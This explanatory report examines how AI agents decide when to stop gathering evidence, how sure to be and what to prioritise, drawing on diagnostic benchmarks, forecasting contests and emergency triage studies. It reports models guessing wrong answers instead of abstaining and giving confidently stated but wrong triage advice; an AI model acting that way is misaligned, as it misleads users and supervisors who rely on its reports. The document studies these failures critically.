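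The ensemble makes 5.6 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients than the budgeted version and costs $4,788 more per patient, or about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on the harm a missed diagnosis would cause, which could range from a young patient's death to an illness that clears up within a week. The benchmark assigns no cost to that harm, so it can show which systems waste money on tests, but it can't determine when a system should stop testing.

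### Were the doctors and the cases a fair comparison?

Nori and colleagues barred the physicians from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources because the answers had been published online. In practice, doctors look things up and ask colleagues. All 21 physicians were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists. The cases also included no healthy patients and nobody with a harmless complaint. An agent that suspected a rare disease in everyone could therefore score well on this benchmark but harm patients in an ordinary clinic by ordering needless scans and biopsies. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms.

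Microsoft answered part of this criticism in a new version of the study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians solved 36% of the journal cases with textbooks and online references, compared with 22% without them. The ban had therefore put the doctors at a disadvantage, but MAI-DxO still solved 83%. Microsoft still did not compare the system with a team of specialists, who usually handle such cases in hospitals.

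The new version also adds 325 emergency department cases. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of these correctly, compared with 46.8% for the physicians. These cases are closer to everyday medicine. But they come from admission records, so they probably include few people whom doctors examined and sent home, and the objection about false alarms still applies.

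According to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, the panel raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the journal cases from 72% to almost 87%, at a slightly lower cost. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel, at similar cost. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rose from 46.4% to almost 69% on its own set of comparisons, but the difference between weak and strong models was larger than the panel's effect. An explicit procedure for listing and challenging hypotheses thus seems to matter most when the case is unusual, which is also when a supervisor has the least experience of how the system behaves.

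### Evidence from emergency records and a real clinic

In April 2026, *Science* published a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the charts of 76 emergency patients, according to M3 Global Research. They graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). At the first point, the model gave an exact or close diagnosis 67% of the time. That was more than 10% above the results of two physicians with the same cases, according to R&D World. Later in the visit, the model's lead was between 2% and 10%.

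This is good evidence that a model can form a reasonable first opinion from very little information. It is weaker evidence that it can choose what to find out, because the researchers supplied the information in stages, so the model did not have to request it.

Wu and colleagues had their ten models choose which tests to order. Their patient records are also messier than the journal's published cases, with missing information and conflicting findings, and the 94 most common diagnoses cover half of the patients. The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, diagnosed only about half of the 400 cases correctly. It also had the lowest median cost, $105, which was less than a third of any other general-purpose model's when all of them worked from text alone.

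For a patient, the more important figure is how often a model missed a disease that can kill within hours. Of the 400 patients, 139 had such a disease: a heart attack, a blood clot in the lungs, a tear in the aorta, a collapsed lung or fluid compressing the heart. Qwen3.8-27B, which had the best average score, gave a seriously wrong diagnosis in 30.2% of these cases. A sister model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had a slightly lower average score but missed only 24.5%. The worst of the ten models missed 45.3%. A hospital that chose a model by average score would therefore have picked one that missed these diseases more often than its sister model did.

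Wu and colleagues also recruited four emergency physicians in China. On 307 of the cases, the physicians averaged 2.70 out of 5 and missed 33.6% of the dangerous diseases, while Qwen3.8-27B averaged 3.41 and missed 24.8%. These results are weak evidence about doctors in general, because the physicians worked from machine-translated records of an unfamiliar health system, each saw a different set of patients, and their individual miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%.

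The models' miss rates also call for caution. All ten models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the results do not describe the strongest commercial systems. An agent that ordered a test the hospital had never performed got no result and was still charged for it, even if the test was sensible. Some diagnoses were impossible to reach from the records because the deciding evidence came from another hospital or from an image that only the radiologist saw. No model could therefore have scored 100%, and the highest possible score is unknown.

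Studies with live patients have so far given AI a narrower job. Google tested its conversational system AMIE in a primary care clinic, where it took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched every conversation. Google published the results in *The Lancet*, and Schaekermann announced them in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation under the preset safety criteria, but corrected or added to as many as six. The true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3%, which would be a lot of patients in a busy clinic. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it. Doctors also wrote better treatment plans than AMIE, according to Yesil Science's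 *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (2026).

An accurate system does not automatically make its users more accurate. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but left their accuracy unchanged.

### Settling on a diagnosis too early

Chest pain shows how premature closure happens. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, but the level can take hours to rise, so doctors repeat the test and look for a change. When models missed a heart attack in the study by Wu and colleagues, they had looked at about one of the three available troponin results. Once a normal troponin seemed to rule out a heart attack, some models also treated the whole question as settled and never ordered the scan that would have revealed a clot in the lungs or a torn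 aorta.

The worked example shows why stopping here is risky. A negative result lowers the chance of disease, but another test may still be worth ordering if missing the disease would do far more harm than the test. A normal first troponin is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the patient may have arrived before the level rose.

More tests would not have fixed every error, because in 45% of the failed step-by-step cases the same model also failed when it received the whole record at once. In many of these cases, the model focused on one striking finding, such as an abnormal laboratory value or signs of heart failure, and gave it more weight than the patient's history or the trend in the results. This is premature closure in interpreting the evidence, which a rule about when to stop testing cannot correct.

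A model that considers too few explanations can also stop testing too early, because it cannot order a test for a disease it has not considered. Nori and colleagues found that weaker models spent less because they considered fewer diseases and never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the ones they missed. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports similar evidence from a study by Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard. The language models in that study were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. An evaluation that counts only final answers on complete cases would miss that weakness.

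Some models made the opposite mistake and kept ordering tests for too long. Hulu-Med-30A3, one of three medical models that Wu and colleagues tested, sometimes continued until it reached the limit of 20 steps. In those cases, two thirds of its steps were repeated requests for a test whose result did not exist. The medical models scored no better than the best general-purpose models of similar size and reached the limit far more often. Medical training had apparently given them knowledge but not the ability to judge when they had enough evidence.

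Researchers have begun to study the decision to stop gathering evidence as a separate skill. *Ask Before You Diagnose*, a psychiatry benchmark from July 2026, presents each case one section at a time. After each section, the model can diagnose, ask for more information or decline to diagnose. The benchmark compares the section at which the model commits to a diagnosis with the earliest section at which psychiatrists judged the evidence sufficient. A model that commits before that point has diagnosed too early, even if it is correct. An accuracy score counts a lucky guess as a success, but guessing early could produce a wrong diagnosis for the next patient.

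*Safe to Stop?* (2026) proposes a separate program that decides when a diagnostic agent may stop. The program estimates how likely the agent's current diagnosis is to be wrong, then accepts the diagnosis, lets the agent continue or defers the decision. The method uses past cases to select the cheapest stopping rule that keeps the risk of error below a chosen limit, with a statistical guarantee. The program also logs each risk score and decision for later audit. But this kind of guarantee holds only while new patients resemble the past cases, so it is weakest in novel situations, such as the arrival of a new disease, when doctors would most want to rely on it.

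Another remedy is to make an agent argue against itself, which is Dr. Challenger's role in MAI-DxO. When Nori and colleagues read cases where MAI-DxO and o3 disagreed, they found that the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course, while o3 alone seemed to stay with its first impression. The system's own developers reviewed only selected cases, so the findings illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how often it works. The fire officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house likewise stopped acting on his first theory before he knew what was wrong with it.

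### What a hospital could let an agent decide

A hospital can safely give an agent more freedom to gather evidence than to end the search. A needless question wastes a minute, and a nurse can cancel a blood test that makes no sense. The AMIE study supports letting an AI system take histories under supervision, and Microsoft's results suggest that a strong model can usefully propose the next test. The agent should have less freedom to order a biopsy, which can injure the patient, or to stop looking. If it wrongly concludes that a patient's chest pain is harmless and the patient goes home, the mistake may go unnoticed until it is too late to treat the cause.

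For that decision, the hospital needs to know how many dangerous diseases the system misses and how many healthy patients it sends for needless tests, which an average accuracy of 80% or even 87% does not show. The hospital needs these figures for its own patients, including those it would normally send home. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess that would provide some of this information. As Сизов describes it, patients will receive their usual care, those who consent will also interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. Because the system will not direct anyone's treatment, researchers should be able to learn from its mistakes without harming patients.

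People also have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. In the worked example, treating at once was better than doing nothing because a missed disease counted as a loss of 100. If it counted as a loss of only 30, doing nothing would be better, with an expected loss of 6 compared with 8 for treating at once. An agent can do this calculation, but it cannot get the right figure from the test results. If the hospital does not supply one, the agent will act on whatever weighting its training produced.

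The agent also needs a way to hand over the case. In the study by Wu and colleagues, models tried to do something the benchmark did not allow in 211 of 4,000 runs. Most often they tried to manage the patient, for example by waiting for a repeat measurement, giving treatment or calling a consultant. The benchmark counted these as failures, but a careful doctor might also wait or call a consultant. A hospital could let the agent do either, and could require it to name, before closing a case, the most dangerous disease that could explain the symptoms and the result that rules it out. If the only result it can give for a patient with chest pain is one early troponin, the doctor in charge would know to keep the case open.

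## Knowing how sure to be: forecasting contests

In the hospital patient example, the decision to order a test was based on a 20% chance of disease, but we can't tell from one patient whether that figure was accurate. Checking accuracy requires many forecasts and their outcomes, which forecasting contests collect.

### Why the future makes a good test

A model may answer a question about the past from memory, but it has to forecast a future event from evidence. *FutureEval*, a guide to the AI contests run by the forecasting website Metaculus, therefore presents forecasting as a test of finding information, modelling the world and judging under uncertainty.

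A forecasting test works only if the model can't see the outcome. Researchers sometimes test a model on past events that occurred after its training ended, so that they can score its forecasts at once. But a model with a search tool may find an article written after the event. A live contest avoids this by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

An agent can also copy other people's forecasts, so Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots. For some questions, ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier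 Line*, then calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than the market price they received, and that none had reliably beaten it. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly combine market prices. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer.

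### Scoring a probability

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the course of the cold war. They could not all have been right, however expert they sounded. We need to score forecasts to find out who is right and how often.

The most common is the Brier score:

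Brier score = (probability forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If the event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.9² = 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores 0.36. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

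q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from the event's unpredictability, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Someone who forecasts 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Suppose a second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09 because of better discrimination, which is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

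Discrimination can also exist without calibration. A third forecaster gives 60% before every rainy day and 40% before every dry one. These forecasts separate the days perfectly but score 0.16 because the forecaster is underconfident. Anyone with the past record could correct them by treating 60% as certain rain and 40% as certain dry weather. This kind of correction wouldn't help the person who forecasts 30% every day, because the forecast is the same before rainy and dry days.

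### How a forecasting system reaches a number

Metaculus asked in early 2026 whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March, and how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. To answer such questions, a forecasting system first searches for evidence. GreeneiBot2, which won that season's bot tournament, runs several searches in parallel, according to its developer. It gathers news, uses research tools from several companies, and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question.

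The system also needs a base rate, which is how often similar events usually happen. If a central bank has changed its interest rate at six of its last 24 meetings, 25% is a reasonable starting point, which the system can then adjust for the latest news. Metaculus also runs its own simple bots and prompts them to write down the time remaining, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. It also tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

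Most systems then make several estimates and combine them, often by taking the median. If three runs produce 20%, 30% and 80%, the median is 30%, so the outlier has little effect. Combining estimates works when the runs make different mistakes, but not when they share a false assumption. Metaculus found that winning bots also adjust their calibration afterwards and cap extreme probabilities.

This extra machinery matters more than it used to. One of Metaculus's simple bots won the tournament in early 2025, but in spring 2026 none of them reached the top ten. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. A company that asks an ordinary chatbot for a probability may therefore get a less accurate forecast than a contest-winning system would give.

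### Professionals against bots

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot could not earn its place through luck on the shared ones. It then combined each group's forecasts and compared the two teams. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

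100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave a 70% probability to what happened and the bots gave 57%, the bots would score about −20. To score −0.26, the bots would have to give 69.8%.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Professionals significantly ahead? |
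|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons, then nearly caught up. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap. If the bots and the professionals were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The result is a statistical tie, but it doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could still have been nearly five points better.

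The intervals also suggest that the bots became more consistent. The interval shrank by more than half between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, although the number of shared questions barely changed, so the two teams' scores on individual questions must have moved much closer together. For the most part, the average near zero did not hide large misses in both directions.

Single bots are still weaker than the best people. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and in summer four did. Combining bots helps up to a point. The top spring bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because the weak bots moved the combined forecast away from the good bots' forecasts.

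The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest where people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions. Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). It was the first time an AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

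Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026) names Mantic, a London start-up, as the winner. A leaderboard in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) shows Mantic's bot in fifth place on 20 August. The bot climbed four places in the last weeks, so the contest's result depended heavily on a few questions. The comparison between teams is better evidence because it uses about twice as many questions and selects the bots on separate questions.

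### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A different test shows that leading models often guess when they don't know. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that evaluates AI models, built AA-Omniscience from 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model can answer each question or say that it doesn't know. When the test launched, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question.

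Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, which it calls the hallucination rate. In November 2026, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

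A model can have a low rate without knowing much. In September, the lowest rate on the firm's AA-Omniscience results page was 1%, for the very small model MiniCPM5-1B. A model with a high rate can still give more correct answers than wrong ones. Suppose one model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, giving 236 wrong answers. Another knows only 450 but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, giving 22. A user of the first model gets 150 more correct answers and 214 more wrong ones, and may have no way to tell them apart.

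Which model ranks higher depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and abstaining earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right gains by answering if

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k ÷ (1 + k)

If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if it loses 9 points, only when it is more than 90% sure. Artificial Analysis argues that tests without a penalty give models and the companies that train them a reason to attempt every question.

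A forecasting contest doesn't teach abstention either. A bot with little evidence can enter 50% and lose little, so it never has to choose between answering and admitting ignorance. Metaculus also ranks bots by total points, to reduce the role of luck and encourage them to answer more questions. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average score than six of the ten professionals on the shared questions, but it answered only 71 of the 99 and finished fifteenth.

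A system can therefore estimate probabilities well and still guess. It might give its best answer a 30% probability in a contest, then state the same answer as fact when a user asks a plain question. The two tests do not prove that any one system does both, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after these contests and the leading bots are elaborate systems built around models. But a good forecasting record is no evidence that a system will abstain when it should.

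### Setting a threshold for action

If an agent's confidence is well calibrated, the people responsible for it can decide in advance when it should act alone. Suppose an agent checks invoices. Asking a person costs $5 of staff time, and paying a false invoice loses $100. The agent should pay without asking when

(1 − p) × $100 < $5, or p > 95%

where p is the probability that the invoice is genuine. In general, it should act alone when p is greater than 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake). For an invoice where a mistake would lose $10,000, the threshold rises to 99.95%.

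This saves money only if the agent's confidence is accurate. If invoices that the agent rates at 95% are genuine only 85% of the time, paying each one loses $15 on average to save $5 of staff time. An underconfident agent would send staff many invoices that it could have paid safely.

Asking a person also makes sense only if they are likely to know more or can find out. When nobody knows more or can find out, the agent should abstain if doing nothing is safe. Some choices are a person's to make however sure the agent is, so the agent can't always use a confidence threshold to decide whether to escalate.

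### Where a good record stops helping

It is hard to check whether an agent meets a high accuracy threshold. An agent that is right 99.95% of the time makes about one mistake in 2,000 decisions, while one that is right 99.5% of the time makes about ten. A company with fifty large invoices a year would probably see no mistakes from either in that year. The Brier score is also a poor guide to forecasts of rare events. If a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance, a forecaster who calls it impossible worsens the expected score by only a millionth of a point.

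Forecasts can also be well calibrated overall but biased where errors matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some areas with very serious consequences.

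The confidence behind a single decision is also hard to assess, because calibration describes a group of forecasts and one outcome can't confirm or refute a probability. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. AI then solved one. That alone would not show poor calibration, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. But Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in the same direction are much harder to explain by chance.

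They also show how a sound habit can fail when conditions change. Giving extra weight to the status quo works well for most questions, but it produces forecasts that are too low when a field is accelerating. An agent's past record would not reveal the problem until new outcomes came in. Good Judgment makes a related point about ForecastBench. Some of the benchmark's questions can be settled from sports databases or climate records, but Good Judgment says its clients bring problems with little data and no close precedent.

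To choose an action, an agent must predict what will happen if it takes that action, but forecasting contests rarely ask this kind of question. Companies that replace their chief executive often do badly the following year, partly because companies in trouble are more likely to replace them. A forecaster could predict the bad year correctly and still be wrong about whether the replacement helped. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study cause and effect, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the result differs.

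The contest results justify using a tested forecasting system to estimate, for example, whether a supplier will deliver this month. Before a company lets an agent act on its own estimates, it should have a person approve the agent's decisions while it records the agent's confidence and the outcome for each type of decision. A good record on domestic invoices would not justify letting the agent act at the same confidence level on invoices from a new foreign supplier. The company should send those invoices to a person until it has enough outcomes to check the agent's confidence again.

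## Noticing and ranking what matters: emergency triage and an office inbox

A forecasting contest supplies the questions, so forecasters don't have to work out which events matter. A nurse in a crowded emergency department, by contrast, has to notice who in the waiting room is seriously ill, judge how soon each patient needs a doctor, and make some people wait so that others can go first. An agent that looks after an office inbox must similarly find the messages that call for work, judge how urgent each one is, and put some of them off.

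### Why the sickest patient does not always go first

Suppose a doctor has two patients and can treat one now and the other later. Patient A will survive with probability 0.9 if the doctor treats A now and 0.5 if A has to wait. For patient B, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.25. B is in more danger, so a rule of treating the most severe case first would choose B. The expected numbers of survivors are

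A first: 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15

B first: 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8

Treating A first saves 0.35 more lives on average than treating B first, because waiting lowers A's chance of survival by 0.4 and B's by only 0.05. When the doctor can treat only one patient now, the best choice is the patient whose chance of survival would fall most during the wait. By the same rule, a patient with a sore throat can wait, and so can a dying patient whom no treatment would save.

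Ranking patients is therefore harder than rating how ill they are, because it requires forecasting how each patient would do if treated now and if treated later. A patient who looks fairly well may be getting worse quickly. The calculation also counts every life equally, and it cannot rank two patients who would lose the same amount by waiting.

### How ChatGPT Health judged urgency

Doctors and nurses call this sorting "triage". Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on health questions, including how soon to see a doctor. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its advice for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

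They wrote 30 cases in two versions each. One version included only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Three physicians on the team rated the urgency of all 60 vignettes on a four-level scale, from staying at home to going to the emergency department at once. They chose a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

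The researchers varied each vignette in 16 ways. They changed the patient's race and sex, added or left out a remark such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious, and added or left out an obstacle such as a lack of transport. ChatGPT Health had to choose one triage level using only the information in the message, even if it would normally have asked a question first. For vignettes with a single correct level, its results were worst at the two extremes, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

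| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | — | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | — |

In 33 of the 64 emergency responses, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. Twenty-eight of those responses concerned an asthma attack that repeated inhaler use had not fully relieved, and the other five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it missed no emergencies.

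Stroke and severe allergic reactions produce alarming symptoms straight away, while the asthma patient was in danger mainly because their condition was likely to get worse. ChatGPT Health often identified the evidence. In one response, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing but misjudged the urgency, discounting the sign because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Like patient A, the asthma patient was not yet in the worst condition but had a lot to lose by waiting.

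More information did not always help. Adding test results reduced over-triage of the mildest cases from 95.3% to 34.4%. But all five responses that missed ketoacidosis came from the version with laboratory results, where the model treated normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring. In another case, where a patient reported suicidal thoughts, a crisis helpline banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no blood tests and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones, although normal blood tests do not make such a patient any safer.

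Reassurance or false alarm from friends or relatives also affected the advice. In vignettes with two acceptable levels, the advice changed in 13.3% of responses with these remarks, compared with 3.3% without them, though nearly all of the advice stayed within the acceptable range. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

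### How far the answer format explains the misses

The study's headline figure of 51.6% is based on just four vignettes about two conditions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models the same 60 vignettes without the 16 variations. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged 17% of the emergencies. The rate was 21% when the researchers rewrote the vignettes in a patient's own style and asked for a single letter, and 50% when they let the models answer the same messages in prose.

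That figure makes the prose answers look more careless than they were. A typical one told the patient to see somebody that day, and to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or the inhaler stopped working. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged which of the four levels each answer matched, and they often scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours". A physician on the team thought this was the right level for the asthma patient. If that physician is right, most of the original study's missed emergencies were not mistakes, although the three physicians who set the original levels had worked from published guidelines and agreed closely.

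According to Pulse Today, OpenAI similarly objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and said it continually updates the model. But ordinary use can also make triage less accurate. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which a model gave accurate triage advice on its own but became much less accurate when real people supplied the information. Some left out details or misunderstood its replies.

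Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation restored the models' performance. They withdrew that claim after the prose answers to the original cases scored slightly below the letter answers. They tested general models rather than ChatGPT Health, so their experiment can't show how much of ChatGPT Health's error came from the format. The original result suggests that ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies in January 2026 but often gave doubtful advice about one worsening condition, which is too narrow a finding to show that the service misses half of all emergencies.

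Later models under-triaged less often in other tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. Among high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5%. In those cases, they often recognised that the patient was deteriorating badly but advised a slower response because a standard warning sign, such as current violence, was absent. ChatGPT Health made a similar mistake with the asthma patient. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 wrong answers, so a supervisor could not have used their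 stated confidence to find the mistakes.

In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs than older models, and fewer than physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI ran that comparison on its own product. The independent tests also point to improvement, but they used different cases, so the difference between their rates doesn't measure how large it is.

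### The cost of treating everything as urgent

Of the errors Weilnhammer and colleagues counted, 97% were over-triage, which means rating a case as more urgent than it is. Over-triage is safer for a single patient, since it usually wastes an afternoon, while under-triage can be fatal. A system that sent everyone to hospital would never under-triage anybody, but it would not help a nurse decide whom to see next.

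Suppose that 1,000 people ask for advice and 20 of them have an emergency. A cautious system misses one emergency and sends 294 of the other 980 people to hospital needlessly. A less cautious system misses two and sends 49. The cautious system catches one more emergency but causes 245 more needless visits, so it is the better choice if a missed emergency is more than 245 times as bad as a needless visit. That may well be true while the hospital has room. Once it is full, each needless visit also makes somebody else wait, and *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a systematic review, warns that the resulting crowding harms other patients. The right balance therefore changes with the length of the queue, and a system that judges each patient separately cannot account for this.

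General caution may also fail to protect the sickest patients. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model* tested a triage model for children whose training had penalised dangerous misses more heavily. The model made fewer of some dangerous errors than a comparison model that used structured data, but it over-triaged more. It correctly identified only 38.2% of the children in the most urgent category. A hospital using it would have had longer queues and still needed a nurse to identify most of the children in that category.

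### Choosing between two patients

In most of these tests, models rate the urgency of one case. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center came closer to a real queue by asking models which of two patients should go first, as the science journalist Darlene Alexander (2026) describes in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. Using records from two American hospitals, the researchers paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival but only one of whom later got worse. When given neutral clinical information, the models chose the patient who got worse at a rate well above chance.

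The researchers then added one detail to the record of the patient who got worse. A note about frequent emergency department visits changed the choice to the wrong one in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording caused more harm than neutral wording for the same fact. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm. The effects varied a lot between models, so a hospital would have to test the one it planned to use.

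Jarrett and colleagues scored the models against what later happened to the patients, which is an advantage over tests that use a clinician's rating as the right answer. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) also has models compare emergency patients in pairs, but it scores them against the triage nurse's rating, so a model that correctly disagreed with the nurse would lose marks.

A ranking also has to change as evidence arrives. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) had models rate a patient's urgency at five points during an interview with a nurse. Information the patient gave after the main complaint did not improve the ratings. A nurse who relied on such a model could get the wrong rating for a patient who mentioned the worst symptom last.

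### Whose priorities: DARPA's In the Moment

Medical facts do not settle every choice between patients. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, clinicians who rated the same psychiatric case agreed with each other only 63% of the time. On a battlefield, a medic may also have to weigh a comrade against a stranger, or the patient at hand against casualties nobody has found yet. DARPA (2022), the US military's research agency, started its In the Moment programme for decisions of this kind. Its programme manager, Matt Turek, argued that ordinary tests of AI fail here because they depend on people agreeing on the right answer. According to Army Technology, he defines a difficult decision as one on which trusted decision-makers disagree.

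The programme therefore compares a system's choices with those of a particular person. The evaluation team begins by giving a medic a set of triage scenarios and using the answers to measure a few attributes. McVay, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, lists four:

- Merit focus is how far the medic favours patients who were not to blame for what happened.
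- Affiliation focus is how far the medic favours members of the same unit.
- Personal safety is how far the medic puts their own safety first when there is danger.
- Search or stay is how far the medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

The developers then set an AI system to match those measurements. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a version in which a language model scores each possible action on the attributes, and a separate statistical model uses the scores to recommend one. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example with two patients, a thief and a less seriously injured person who had tried to stop the theft. The ordinary system treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse, while the system set to a high regard for merit treats the other person first.

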